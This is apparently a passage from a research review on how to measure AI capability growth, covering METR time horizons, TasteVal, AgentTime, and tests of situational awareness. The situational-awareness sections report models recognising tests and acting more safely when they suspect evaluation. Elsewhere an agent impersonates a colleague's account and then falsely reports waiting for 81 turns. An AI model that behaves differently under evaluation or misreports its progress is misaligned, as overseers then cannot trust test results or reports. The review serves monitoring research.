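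Zhao applied this to METR's data and found no model with clear evidence of falling risk. For the five strongest models in METR's original data, pairs of attempts from different batches pointed to rising risk, as one would expect if early errors cause later ones. The newer data are less clear. Nine of the ten strongest models showed the same pattern when Zhao used all pairs and all tasks, but none did when the analysis included only tasks that people had been timed on.

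Zhao's method also assumes that a two-hour task is like a one-hour task that goes on for longer. If longer tasks involve a harder kind of work, the same results could appear without errors building up. Researchers would have to test agents on the same task at several lengths to find out, for example by stopping a project at different points.

Longer tasks in METR's suite often differ in kind from shorter ones. *You're gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR* describes the suite as three benchmarks joined together, the hardest of which is made up of machine learning research. A model that gets better at machine learning research will therefore appear able to handle longer tasks in general. Claude Opus 4.6 may be an example. Without the suite's public tasks, its horizon drops by 40%, from about 12 hours to just over 7, almost entirely because of the research problems from RE-Bench. The previous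 Claude model failed every attempt at one of these problems, while Opus 4.6 succeeded every time. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on these tasks, and METR notes that the model is unusually good at optimisation problems in general.

Timing people who already have the right expertise leaves out the time they would spend learning it, but a model still needs that expertise to do the task. Its horizon therefore depends on both persistence and knowledge, and their relative importance can change with task length and between fields. If biology tasks demand more specialist knowledge than software tasks of the same length, similar growth in the two horizons could reflect better persistence in one and better knowledge in the other.

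The ability to complete long tasks may mean something different when the tasks are very long. Cotra points out that a one-hour debugging job is almost impossible to divide among several people, while a month-long project is fairly easy to divide and may even benefit from it. An AI that reliably completed 80-hour tasks might therefore manage projects of any size by passing pieces to copies of itself. Cotra doubts that this would fully work, since splitting a six-month project cleanly enough might itself take two months. Cunningham has proposed measuring difficulty by how long a large team would need.

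### Whether capability has equal units

Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, objects to measuring how fast AI improves. Calling progress exponential, or one model a big leap, requires a scale on which each extra unit means the same amount of improvement, just as each extra degree Celsius means the same rise in temperature. Lewis argues that no scale of AI capability has this property. Benchmarks can rank models, but a small gain in score could reflect a large gain in capability, or the reverse. For example, Lewis thinks an AI that could make scientific breakthroughs at all would transform the world, and a higher success rate would add little. On this view, questions such as "how fast is AI progressing?" have no answer.

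The objection also applies to time horizons. Two hours are exactly twice one hour, but the hours measure human work, and equal steps in human work don't always correspond to equal steps for AI, as in the flat stretch between 2 and 30 minutes. Nguyen and Fithian's ability scale does have equal units in one sense, because under their model each step up multiplies an AI's odds of success on any task by the same factor. But this is still a convention, and it is no reason to think that doubling the odds of fixing a bug matters as much as doubling the odds of designing a weapon.

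Monitors can do part of their job just by ranking models. A ranking can show that a new model is better than the last and can complete a job no earlier model could, which is often what a safety threshold depends on. Monitors can also forecast when a measure will reach a given level if it has risen steadily, whatever its units mean. Kwa defends the time horizon mainly for this purpose, arguing that the long-run trend and the date it reaches a month of work, around 2030, matter more than any single model's horizon. But a ranking isn't enough to support the claim that AI is advancing equally fast in biology and software. Parallel trends in task length, measured in human hours, would show only that the hours had grown by similar factors in both fields.

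Kwa's forecast avoids the problem of units, but it extends the trend to tasks of 167 working hours, more than five times as long as any in METR's suite. Nguyen and Fithian see no reason why difficulty must keep rising at the same rate beyond the present limit. When models reach week-long tasks, horizons will rise sharply if difficulty levels off again there, or stall if it increases faster.

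## Experiments on tool use, learning from feedback and situational awareness

When a model's time horizon gets longer, its persistence or its knowledge may have improved, or both. The same problem arises with the other three cross-cutting capabilities. A model may correct a failed biology protocol because it learned from the failure or because it had already read about the usual fix. To separate an ability from subject knowledge, researchers must hold the knowledge fixed while varying the use of the ability. To show that the ability is general and growing, they must also repeat the experiment in several fields and with several generations of models. Most experiments from 2025 and 2026 do only part of this.

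### Tool use

The best way to isolate the effect of tools is to test one model on the same tasks with and without them. The model knows the same things both times, so the difference in scores comes from the tools. Suppose tools raise a model's score by 20 percentage points in biology and 50 in cybersecurity. If they raise its successor's scores by 30 and 60 points, tool use has probably improved in general. If only the cybersecurity gain grows, the successor may just be better with security programs. Part of any gain also comes from what the tool supplies rather than from the model's skill in using it, as when a web search returns the answer.

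Ofengenden and Andriushchenko (2026), in *AgentTime*, ran a small experiment of this kind. They asked three agents to estimate how long they had spent on each of 23 tasks they had finished. With a tool that reported the elapsed time, the answers were almost exact. Without the tool but with access to the session's log, they were still close, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol was typically off by 7%. The estimates were badly wrong only when the researchers also removed timestamps and other clues. Sol was then typically off by a factor of 5.4, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra by about 2.6. Ten of the tasks were science questions, and without them the factors fall to between 1.4 and 2.0. So information about time helped more on some kinds of task than on others, and the tool added little when the log already contained that information.

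Two studies tested harder tool use than reading a clock, keeping the tools the same and changing the scaffold. In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) tested Claude Opus 4.8 on eight AI research tasks with two scaffolds. When the model only planned experiments and another copy of it wrote the code, it used computing power 0.84 times as efficiently as the best human experts. When it did everything itself, the figure was 0.80, a difference well within the noise. However, on its own it trained about three times as many models but scored its work roughly half as often.

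Ofengenden and Andriushchenko tested Anthropic's Fable 5.1 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in both Claude Code, Anthropic's scaffold, and Codex, OpenAI's. They gave the agents 18 exam questions and 16 practical tasks and asked them to work for a set time. In both scaffolds, Astra adjusted its working time to the request far more than Fable did, and the gap between the models was more than four times the effect of changing the scaffold. But the scaffold had a large effect on a stricter measure, finishing within 5% of the requested time, which Astra did in 61% of its runs in Codex and 27% in Claude Code.

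These effects are much smaller than GPT-4 Turbo's gain from a better scaffold in the Naptime project. *The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,547 papers, also reports that the scaffold often limits how long a task an agent can finish. One likely explanation is that Naptime replaced a poor scaffold with a good one, while the 2026 studies compared scaffolds that were already good. If so, monitors should expect sudden gains from tools mainly in fields where nobody has yet built a good scaffold.

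TasteVal also gives a rough idea of how much a better scaffold helps now. Jaffe and Sherburn made one that kept Claude Opus 5.0 thinking between experiments instead of waiting. The model's efficiency rose by an estimated 38%, about as much as the best models gained in six weeks in 2026, but the uncertainty range included no gain. The runs cost 53% more.

Newer models may depend less on simplified scaffolds. GPT-4 and GPT-4o, OpenAI models from 2023 and 2024, couldn't use tools reliably over many steps, so Jaffe and Sherburn gave them a simplified scaffold in which they only had to describe the next experiment. In preliminary runs, the later models o1 and o3 did equally well with the simplified scaffold and the ordinary one. This suggests that models crossed a threshold, but the evidence doesn't provide a doubling time and covers only AI research. Chen and colleagues list separating the model's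 contribution to long-task ability from the scaffold's among the field's most important open measurement problems.

### Learning from results in AI research

TasteVal mainly tests learning from feedback. Jaffe and Sherburn call the ability "experimental taste", meaning skill in choosing experiments and drawing conclusions from their results. They keep the eight tasks secret so that companies can't train on them, but they published an example that isn't in the test. In it, a researcher has to choose training text from a large pool of web pages in nine languages, so that a small language model trained on that text predicts good-quality text in all nine.

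The model under test proposes one experiment at a time. A fixed coding agent, Claude Opus 4.8, runs it on a single H100, a specialised AI chip, and reports the results. The model then decides what to try next, until it has used 40 hours of chip time. Since every model directs the same coding agent, a model's own programming skill should make little difference. Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 human experts to do the same job with the same agent, with at least two experts on each task, and used the best human attempt at each task as the baseline.

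The main measure is a compute multiplier. If the best expert needs 40 chip-hours to reach a certain score and a model needs 20, the model's multiplier is 2. A separate measure compares final scores regardless of the computing power used. The table shows both measures for five models, with the best expert attempts set at 1.

| Model | Compute multiplier | Final score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.03 | 0.22 |
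| GPT-5 | 0.12 | 0.53 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.28 | 0.70 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.84 | 1.01 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 2.30 | 1.14 |

The compute multiplier of the best models doubled every 14 months until December 2025 and has doubled every 3.0 months since (95% interval 1.7 to 5.0 months). The final score has doubled every 14.6 months over the whole period, with no clear acceleration. Between GPT-5.2 and Opus 5.5, the multiplier rose about eightfold and the final score rose by a factor of 1.6. The two probably differ because later experiments bring smaller improvements, so a slightly better result can save an expert many hours. A monitor who used the three-month figure to measure how fast research results are improving would greatly overestimate the rate.

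TasteVal separates research judgement from programming, but not from knowledge of the field. The experts had research experience related to their tasks, and each spent 4 to 16 paid hours reading before starting. The models could search the web. Anyone who already knows which method works can propose it in the first experiment and learn little afterwards. Published knowledge was clearly useful, since 72% of the experts' official submissions combined existing methods in a new way, and no official submission by an expert or a model contained a component new to the literature.

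Some results suggest that a good start matters most. When Jaffe and Sherburn cut every run short at 5 hours, the models ranked in almost the same order as at 40 hours (a rank correlation of 0.94). Other results suggest that newer models make better use of feedback. Fable 5.1 was still improving its chosen solution after 30 hours in 43% of runs, compared with 21% for GPT-5. Recent growth in the compute multiplier was also slower with shorter budgets, as one would expect if newer models learn more from later experiments. For budgets of 10 hours or more, however, the difference was within the uncertainty.

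Jaffe and Sherburn also removed some of the feedback on four tasks by hiding the scoring method and the running scores. Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54, and the older Opus 4.5's from 0.14 to 0.057. If Opus 5.0 owed its lead mainly to better use of the scores, it should have lost a larger share of its efficiency than Opus 4.5, but it lost a slightly smaller share. With only four tasks, neither fall was statistically significant. Both models responded by building their own tests. Opus 5.0 often used public data similar to what it guessed was in the hidden test, while Opus 4.5 mostly reused its training data, which often predicted the real score poorly. Opus 5.0 may therefore be better at creating feedback, which would help in fields where feedback is slow or missing.

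The models beat the experts on efficiency but weren't better at every part of the job. In the strongest human runs, the experts first checked how much scores varied by chance and later ignored any single improvement smaller than that. Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment to check for luck. Models are also improving only slowly at predicting experimental results. Given the description of an experiment and the scores of earlier ones, they have closed half the gap between assuming the last score will repeat and making the best possible prediction. On the present trend, they would close 90% of it by October 2030.

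Judging research before there are any results may be a separate skill. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked models to choose between pairs of AI safety proposals. Claude Fable 5 agreed with experienced researchers 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for human researchers.

### Feedback in other kinds of work

All eight TasteVal tasks are in AI research, and a model's multiplier often differs by orders of magnitude between them. If the ability varies that much within one field, a high average there is weak evidence about the model's ability in biology or law.

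Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, studied feedback in 95 failed runs of web research and software work by systems in which several agents work together. In 72% of the runs, something in the record contradicted the agents' mistake before the run failed. In 88% of those cases, or about 60 runs, no agent acted on that feedback.

In one example, an agent at a simulated software company had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where to find some code. It renamed its account "Alex Turner", sent the question to someone else, and then reported for 81 turns that it was waiting for a reply. Two observations during the run showed what had gone wrong.

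Wang and colleagues used an AI model, Claude, to annotate the runs. They studied only failures, so their figures can't show how often agents notice a mistake and recover, or whether newer agents do so more often. Kwa and colleagues had earlier found that o1 repeated failed actions much less often than GPT-4, which is at least one sign of improvement.

A purer test of learning would use rules the experimenters had invented, so that no model could have read about them. For instance, a model could be given the same number of attempts to learn each of a made-up chemical system, legal code and network protocol. The experimenters would measure how much it improved between its first and last attempts. If newer models improved faster in all three, they would have gained a general ability to learn from feedback.

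To test learning across sessions, the experimenters would close the session and return later with new problems under the same rules. Success would depend partly on memory, which Chen and colleagues distinguish from the length of a task and the amount of text a model can process at once. A model that can read a million tokens at once may still start every session with no record of the last. In TasteVal's preliminary runs, limiting such models to 200,000 tokens made no difference to their performance, so they did not need the larger context. But TasteVal tests learning within a single run, and AgentTime starts every run with a fresh session, so neither can show whether an agent uses what it learned in one job on the next.

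### How tests measure situational awareness

Tests of situational awareness measure what a model knows about itself and its setting. The Situational Awareness Dataset, a 2024 collection of such tests, covers seven components of this knowledge. In one task, the model reads a short text and decides whether it comes from a test or from ordinary use.

*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i et al., 2026) is a larger version of that test. It uses 746 records of AI conversations and agent sessions, 413 from tests and 333 from real use. The researchers showed each record to a model and asked up to five questions about it, such as whether the person seemed to want practical help or to be assessing the model. Each record's score was the share of answers that pointed to a test. Because some questions work better for some models, the researchers used a fifth of the records to choose the best set of questions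 for each model.

The main measure is the probability that a random test record gets a higher score than a random real one. Guessing gives 0.5, and perfect recognition gives 1. Across 12 models, it ranged from 0.76 to 0.89. In each of the three families of closed models, the newest model did best. The figure rose from 0.76 to 0.89 for Anthropic, from 0.78 to 0.83 for OpenAI and from 0.76 to 0.87 for Google. Each family has only two or three models, which is too few to estimate how fast the figure is rising.

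The ability to recognize tests seems to extend across subjects, since models gave high scores to tests of programming, general knowledge, cybersecurity and office work. But these scores alone don't show that models can tell tests from real use, because a model that called everything a test would also give tests high scores. In a separate experiment by Li and colleagues, six models gave real coding sessions an average score of about 0.5, so false alarms were common.

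The wording of the question also mattered. GPT-5.4 almost never answered that certain software and office tasks were tests when the researchers asked about the likely motive behind them, but it nearly always did when they asked where the tasks came from. Using a fixed set of questions for every model could lower a result by up to 0.08, more than the 0.06 gap between the newest OpenAI and Anthropic models.

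### How often models suspect a test

A model that can recognise a test when asked may not otherwise consider whether it is being tested. *Evaluation Awareness*, from the policy research group IAPS, describes AISI's tests of Claude Opus 4.6. The model correctly identified tests more often than its predecessor (80% against 72%) but remarked less often that it was being tested (2.3% of interactions against 11%). Counting such remarks therefore gives only a minimum for how often a model recognises a test, and the count can fall even as models get better at recognising tests.

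Anthropic also looks for suspicion in a model's internal activity. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) describes the method. An investigator examines each transcript with tools for reading that activity, and a judge scores the evidence from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means the evidence links the suspicion to a choice the model made. The share of transcripts scoring 6 or more was 32% for Claude Opus 5, 35% for Mythos 5.1, 36% for Opus 5.5 and 43% for Mythos 5.2.

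Other researchers have read what models write during tasks. *The Evaluation Differential* (2026) gives a rate for Claude Opus 4.7 from one of Anthropic's alignment tests, which examine a model's behavior rather than its capabilities. *SayDo* (2026) measured models' suspicion while they controlled simulated robots in hazardous situations. Jaffe and Sherburn checked 16 TasteVal runs by each of two models. The rates in the table depend heavily on the task and on what the researchers counted.

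| Source | Model | What counted | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| IAPS | Claude Opus 4.6 | Identifying a test correctly | 80% |
| IAPS | Claude Opus 4.6 | Mentioning being in a test | 2.3% of interactions |
| cheema | Claude Mythos 5.2 | Internal evidence linking suspicion to a choice | 43% of transcripts |
| *The Evaluation Differential* | Claude Opus 4.7 | Voicing suspicion | About 9% of transcripts |
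| *SayDo* | Several, mostly DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | Suspicion in written reasoning, single reply | 19% of episodes |
| *SayDo* | Several, mostly DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | Suspicion in written reasoning, continuous control | 6% of episodes |
| Jaffe and Sherburn | Claude Fable 5.1 | Discussing a grader or verifier | About half of 16 runs |
| Jaffe and Sherburn | GPT-6 Astra | Any written sign of suspicion | None of 16 runs |

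*Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) found extremely low rates of voiced suspicion in its own tests. So a monitor can't assume that a rate from one field holds in another. Even within robot control, suspicion was three times as common when the model gave a single reply as when it acted and watched the results.

A model can also be wrong when it suspects that a situation is artificial. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly et al., 2026) examined an incident in which a model treated real people as part of a simulation. Situational awareness means correctly recognising the setting, so tests have to include real situations as well as artificial ones.

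### Why recognising tests deserves separate tracking

A weakness in tool use lowers a model's score on tasks that need tools. Recognition of tests can distort results in any subject area, because the model may behave differently when it thinks someone is testing it. The size of the distortion depends on how often the model suspects a test and how much the suspicion changes its behaviour:

m = q × u + (1 − q) × v

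Here m is the measured rate of some behaviour, q is the share of test episodes in which the model suspects a test, u is the rate in those episodes, and v is the rate in the rest. If the model never suspects a test in real use, the true rate is v.

In *SayDo*, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash acted unsafely in 24% of episodes in which it suspected a test and in 39% of the others. At those rates, a test that the model suspected 20% of the time would show 36% unsafe behaviour, close to the true 39%. If suspicion rose to 80%, the test would show 27%, a fall of a quarter, although nothing had changed in real use. If suspicion rose in every field at once, this false improvement would look like a general trend.

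This calculation assumes that suspicion causes the difference in behaviour, but an obviously dangerous scene might make a model both more cautious and more suspicious. *SayDo* found that suspicion had no systematic influence on outcomes overall. In one episode, the model noted that it was probably in a simulated test and that refusing might be the correct response, then carried out the instruction anyway. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites one study in which voiced suspicion had little effect on behaviour, and another in which recognising a test and acting on that recognition varied independently.

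Experimenters can check whether knowing about a test causes a model to behave differently by telling it that it is in one. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave models a task with a tempting shortcut and added a sentence saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agents' behaviour. The sentence cut the share of runs in which Claude Fable 5.2 took the shortcut from 34% to 7%, but for Fable 5.1 the share fell only from 57% to 53%. This was a quick experiment on one task, but it suggests that closely related models can respond very differently to the same knowledge. A monitor therefore needs to measure how a model's behaviour changes when it knows it is in a test, as well as whether it recognises the test. cheema criticises Anthropic for reporting little about the change in behaviour.

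Models can also recognise tests of ability. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance* (2026) describes cases in which the model recognised a web-research benchmark, which put its results in doubt. An outside evaluator has declined to give an alignment assessment because the model appeared to recognise the test. Li and colleagues recommend that evaluators report how recognisable a test is alongside its results, which would let readers judge how far to trust those results.

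### Finishing a task and managing time

AgentTime tests whether agents know how much time has passed and act on it, an ability close to situational awareness. It also shows that long-task completion is a narrower ability than it sounds. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko took 222 tasks from 18 benchmarks, removed the original time limits, and asked each agent to work for a particular time, from about a minute to 60 hours. Each agent attempted every task three times, with a different requested time each time. In other runs, the agents forecast how long they would need and worked without a time request.

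| | Claude Fable 5.1 | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs within 5% of the requested time | 4% | 39% | 63% |
| Typical miss when following a request | 2.9-fold | 1.8-fold | 1.2-fold |
| Increase in working time when asked for 16 times more | 1.9-fold | 5.0-fold | 12.1-fold |
| Typical miss when forecasting own working time | 2.6-fold | 3.8-fold | 2.9-fold |

Fable mostly worked for as long as the task seemed to need, regardless of the time requested. On one difficult question with a 75-second limit, it thought for ten minutes before checking the clock and answered after 15 minutes. Astra kept to the requested time far better than Fable but was slightly worse at predicting how long it would take, so following a schedule and predicting one are different skills.

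How well an agent kept to the requested time had little to do with whether it finished the work. For each agent, nearly two thirds of tasks received the same score with the longest time request as with the shortest, and only about a quarter received a higher one. An agent can also fill the requested time without spending all of it on new work. Of the 158 Astra runs that the researchers could classify, Astra slept in 14 after apparently finishing the task, and in 74 it spent the last part of the run rechecking earlier work.

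Some of Fable's poor timekeeping may be habit rather than inability, since it responded much more to the requested time on open-ended work, such as improving a program that could always be better. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko also used only one wording of the instruction and ran each combination of agent, task and requested time only once. Whatever the cause, monitors can't infer from a long time horizon that an agent will keep working for a day or stop when its time runs out. Nor is poor timekeeping reassuring, since an agent could still finish a dangerous task early or late.

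### Whether the four abilities rise together

Newer models are generally better at long tasks, at research that depends on feedback and at recognising when they are being tested. Release date could account for part of this pattern, as in Zhu's benchmark data, so comparing growth rates is a more demanding test.

Jaffe and Sherburn plotted the compute multiplier against the Epoch Capabilities Index. The multiplier doubled with every 15.7 points on the index until GPT-5.2, and has doubled with every 4.6 points since. Because the multiplier's doubling time fell from 14 months to 3, these figures imply that the index sped up from about 1.1 to 1.5 points a month, or by less than 40%, while the growth rate of research efficiency rose nearly fivefold. A monitor using the old relationship would have seen the index accelerate but greatly underestimated the effect on AI research.

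Long-task ability and research efficiency have also not always risen together. Between GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5, METR's 50% time horizon roughly doubled, while the compute multiplier stayed at 0.12. With Opus 4.6, the horizon more than doubled again and the multiplier rose to 0.40. The estimates are uncertain, and METR had changed its suite by then, so the mismatch could be noise around a shared trend. Even so, these results give little support for using one measure to predict the other over a few months.

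Comparing models from the same period removes much of the effect of release date. Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra were nearly equal in TasteVal, with compute multipliers of 1.72 and 1.60 and final scores of 1.09 and 1.13. Yet Astra was on time in 63% of AgentTime runs and Fable in 4%, and only Fable discussed a grader in the TasteVal transcripts. Two models can't establish a correlation, and a model may have recognised things it didn't write in the transcripts. But someone relying on a single general score would have treated the two as nearly interchangeable, despite differences that matter when deciding how long to leave an agent alone or how far to trust its test results.

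Answering this properly would require testing the same models on all four abilities in several fields, with enough models from each period to separate ability from release date. Researchers do not even have the repeated measurements of tool use that this comparison requires. Until those data exist, monitors can treat the four abilities as related but should measure each one directly. Whenever they measure anything else, they should also check whether the models recognize that they are being tested.

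## Results on judgment-heavy work and inside AI companies

TasteVal and the time horizon both rely on tasks with a clear goal and a score that a program can calculate. Much real work has neither. A manager may ask for a better safety test without saying what "better" means, and it may take months to find out whether the result was any good. In July, METR (2026) raised this problem for AI research, noting that benchmark problems often don't resemble frontier research. An agent might solve textbook problems well and still be unable to improve algorithms that experts have already tuned heavily.

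As with subject areas, models could be at a lower level on such work, or they could be improving at it more slowly.

### Messy tasks and human graders

Kwa and colleagues rated the longer tasks in their original data on 16 features that make work "messy", such as a situation that changes while the agent is working. Models did much worse on the messier tasks but improved at about the same rate on them as on the tidier ones. The similar rate of improvement favours a general measure, but the tasks covered a narrow range of messiness. None had more than half of the 16 features, and Kwa and colleagues thought that writing a good research paper would have at least nine.

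METR reports that agents also perform substantially worse when people judge their work as a whole than when automatic checks score it. In its 2025 study, Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 real tasks from two large open-source projects. Its code passed the automatic tests on 38% of them, but none of it was ready to use. The usual faults were inadequate testing, missing documentation and untidy code. METR estimated that a developer would need 20 to 30 minutes to fix a solution that had passed, about a third of the time needed for the whole task.

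Project maintainers have also rejected about half of the AI-written solutions that passed the tests in SWE-bench, because of poor code quality or broken conventions. That share could well fall, since companies can train models to write documentation and follow a project's conventions. If it stayed the same, no model could succeed more than about half the time by the maintainers' standard, and none would ever have an 80% horizon. The 18-job study tested only one model, so it shows a level of performance but not a rate of growth.

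### METR's November update

In November 2026, Kinniment and colleagues added a set of longer tasks, called TH2, to METR's task suite, which the best models had nearly exhausted. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) relays a report by The Information that the time horizon, the length of tasks models can complete as measured by how long they take a person, is doubling about every 3.6 months. Recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a work week.

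A doubling time of 3.6 months gives tenfold growth in a year, compared with eightfold for four months. That difference is small given the errors in human completion times. The trend's continuation beyond the range of the old suite matters more, since a 40-hour week is 2.5 times the 16 hours above which METR had stopped trusting its measurements. However, the lengths of the new tasks are largely estimates, and an error that grows with task length would distort the measurement of recent growth.

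METR also tested work that calls for judgment. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises an article in MIT Technology Review, describes two of the tests. In one, models designed new evaluations of AI systems, and METR's staff scored the designs and considered none of them useful. In the other, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

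Designing evaluations is part of AI research, so the first result is directly relevant to whether AI can automate that research. The standard is also high, because the judges design evaluations professionally. But a count of useful designs would be a poor measure of improvement, because it stays at zero while models get steadily better and then rises suddenly once they reach the standard.

METR's ratings of the designs show more improvement. A year ago, models were "clearly below the bar", while newer ones such as Claude Opus 5.5 are "borderline above the bar", though Faisal's headline summary is that no model cleared it. Perhaps a design can meet a minimum standard without being one that METR's researchers would want to use, which would reconcile the ratings with the count of zero.

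The change in ratings suggests that judgment is improving along with long-task ability. But a step from one verbal rating to another can't be converted into a doubling time or compared with tenfold growth in the time horizon. Matt Putz, one of the researchers behind the update, expects trends on hard-to-check work to remain difficult to establish. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who welcomed the more open-ended tests, wasn't surprised that models fell short on them and thought much more work was needed.

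### Work delegated inside OpenAI

AI companies have another source of evidence in the real work their researchers give to agents all day. For *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (September 2026), OpenAI used an AI classifier to judge whether coding agents had succeeded in researchers' sessions. It grouped the tasks by the estimated time a person would need and calculated a success rate for each group. It left out sessions with an uncertain outcome and any data point with fewer than 50 sessions or 50 users.

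Success rates generally rose between January and July. Agents still needed a lot of steering, and people intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks estimated to take four to eight hours.

A second report, OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), followed on 18 November. It used a stricter measure, counting only tasks that agents completed without anyone stepping in. According to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026), the success rate rose from 23% in March to 46% in October on tasks estimated to take two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks estimated to take four to eight hours.

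These tasks are much closer to real work than benchmark tasks are, but they are not a representative sample of it. Checking whether a program runs is easier than judging whether advice about a research direction was good, so leaving out uncertain outcomes probably removes much of the judgment-heavy work. The success rate across everything researchers delegate could therefore be lower than 46%.

OpenAI also acknowledges that the mix of tasks changed, which could produce a rising trend even if the agents stayed the same. For example, agents might succeed at 60% of routine three-hour jobs and 10% of unusual ones. If 26% of the jobs that researchers delegate are routine, the overall success rate is 23%. If researchers learn what agents are good at and the routine share rises to 72%, the success rate rises to 46%, which would account for all of OpenAI's reported improvement without a better model.

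The success rate could also understate how much the agents had improved if researchers began trusting them with harder three-hour jobs. OpenAI found in September that researchers were delegating higher-level and longer tasks more often. Sorting tasks by estimated time corrects for length but not for how much judgment a three-hour job requires.

Success also varied greatly with the kind of work. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but only 25% of complex coding tasks involving inference (running trained models). If both kinds of task took people equally long, METR's formula with a slope of 0.6 would give a 16-fold gap in time horizons. The checks are probably shorter, so the real gap may be smaller. Still, an average for "AI research" hides differences that could be as large as those between some subject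 areas.

People still did most of the high-level planning, which made up a minimal share of what OpenAI's coding agents wrote in September. Researchers interviewed for the November report criticised the agents' research judgment and complained about "AI slop". They credited people with the ideas behind GPT-6 Astra that they discussed, but said Codex agents had helped produce key insights for training its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra.

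Agents that fail more than half the time can still be very useful. OpenAI asked 101 people how much of their team they would give up for three months' access to the best agents, and the median answer was 40%. More than two thirds of researchers had at least four agents running at once at their daily peak. A researcher can discard a failed attempt when it uses little time or compute and is easy to spot.

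### Naam's comparison with benchmarks

The technology writer Ramez Naam (2026) argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that data from inside companies contradict forecasts based on the time horizon. Naam compares horizons at 80% success on real work and on benchmarks. For real work, Naam uses OpenAI's internal results and Google's figures from the Gemini 4 Argon model card, which describes the model and its tests. For benchmarks, Naam estimates the METR horizon implied by a model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index.

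For the same models, the benchmark-based horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times as long as Google's. Naam also estimated a horizon of 26.7 hours for the best model available on 1 September, which was 133 times OpenAI's internal horizon (about 12 minutes) and 177 times Google's (about 9 minutes).

Naam blames the way people build benchmarks. Even within computer science, benchmark makers favour tidy tasks over messy, ordinary work because a program has to score the results.

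Naam also argues that the gap is growing. Between June and October, OpenAI's internal 80% horizon grew far more slowly than predicted by either an extension of METR's trend or *AI 2027*, a well-known scenario of rapid progress towards superintelligence. If Naam is right, the growth of the gap is a bigger problem for monitors than its 33-fold size.

### How much of the gap the replies explain

Part of the gap may come from whose time the two scales measure. METR times people who are new to a project, and on METR's own code, newcomers took 5 to 18 times as long as staff. If OpenAI's estimates describe researchers who already know the company's code, the same job could count as ten hours on METR's scale and one hour on OpenAI's. Correcting for a 5- to 18-fold difference would reduce Naam's ratio of 33 to between about 2 and 7. METR's comparison covered only a few repairs, so the right correction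 for research could be very different.

If Jonas Moss is right that METR's 80% horizons are about ten times too long, correcting for that alone would reduce the ratio of 33 to about 3. The two corrections can't both be that large, because together they would imply that agents are better at OpenAI's real work than at benchmark tasks.

One of the three objections Naam responds to is that the Epoch Capabilities Index may not be the ideal measure. TasteVal gives some reason to worry about this, since the relation between the index and research efficiency changed sharply around the end of 2025. But METR's November result allows a rough check. If its horizon of one work week refers to 50% success, and 80% horizons are still four to six times shorter, GPT-6 Astra's 80% horizon is about 7 to 10 hours. Multiplying OpenAI's 12 minutes by 33 gives 6.6 hours. The conversion from the index therefore doesn't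 seem to have created the gap with OpenAI, though the 26.7-hour estimate is much less well supported because it is close to the length of the longest tasks in METR's old suite.

Another objection is that Anthropic may be far ahead of OpenAI and Google. That could help explain why the ratio for OpenAI rises from 33 to 133 when Naam uses the best model available instead of matching models, but not the ratio of 33 itself, which comes from comparing OpenAI's models with themselves.

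Some evidence suggests that Anthropic is moving quickly. Anthropic estimates that Claude led 26% of its AI research and development work in August, up from less than 1% in February. "Led" means that Claude completed most of a task from a broad prompt while a person supervised. The estimate weights tasks by human working time and relies partly on ratings by Claude itself. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), whose evaluators had access to internal evidence, found that Anthropic's models were improving on clearly defined tasks at 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

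Neither figure can be compared with OpenAI's 46%. Anthropic's figure measures how much work Claude leads under supervision, and METR's concerns the kind of tidy task that Naam considers misleading. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying that the evidence could help other developers move faster. METR adds that much of the redacted evidence could be interpreted in several ways. Naam calls the redactions irresponsible and wants Anthropic to publish data as detailed as OpenAI's.

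The third objection is that a company's records will contain some impossible tasks. A researcher may ask an agent to fix a fault in someone else's system, or to make an unworkable idea work. METR removes such tasks from its suite when it finds them.

Even a small share of impossible tasks can greatly shorten the measured 80% horizon. Suppose 15% of delegated tasks are impossible. To succeed at 80% of all tasks, an agent must succeed at about 94% of the possible ones (0.80 / 0.85). With a slope of 0.6, the agent reaches 94% only on tasks about five times shorter than those on which it reaches 80%, so the measured 80% horizon would be about five times too short. The 50% horizon would be too short by a factor of only 1.5. If more than 20% of the tasks were impossible, no agent could have an 80% horizon.

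These corrections could plausibly account for most of a 33-fold gap. They do less to explain why the gap would grow. For instance, if the share of impossible tasks stays at 15%, the measured horizon is too short by the same factor every month, so its doubling time doesn't change.

### A lower level or slower growth

OpenAI's published success rates allow a rough check on growth. The calculation below treats the two groups of tasks as 2.8 and 5.7 hours long, the geometric mean of the endpoints of each range. It then fits METR's logistic curve through the two success rates for each month.

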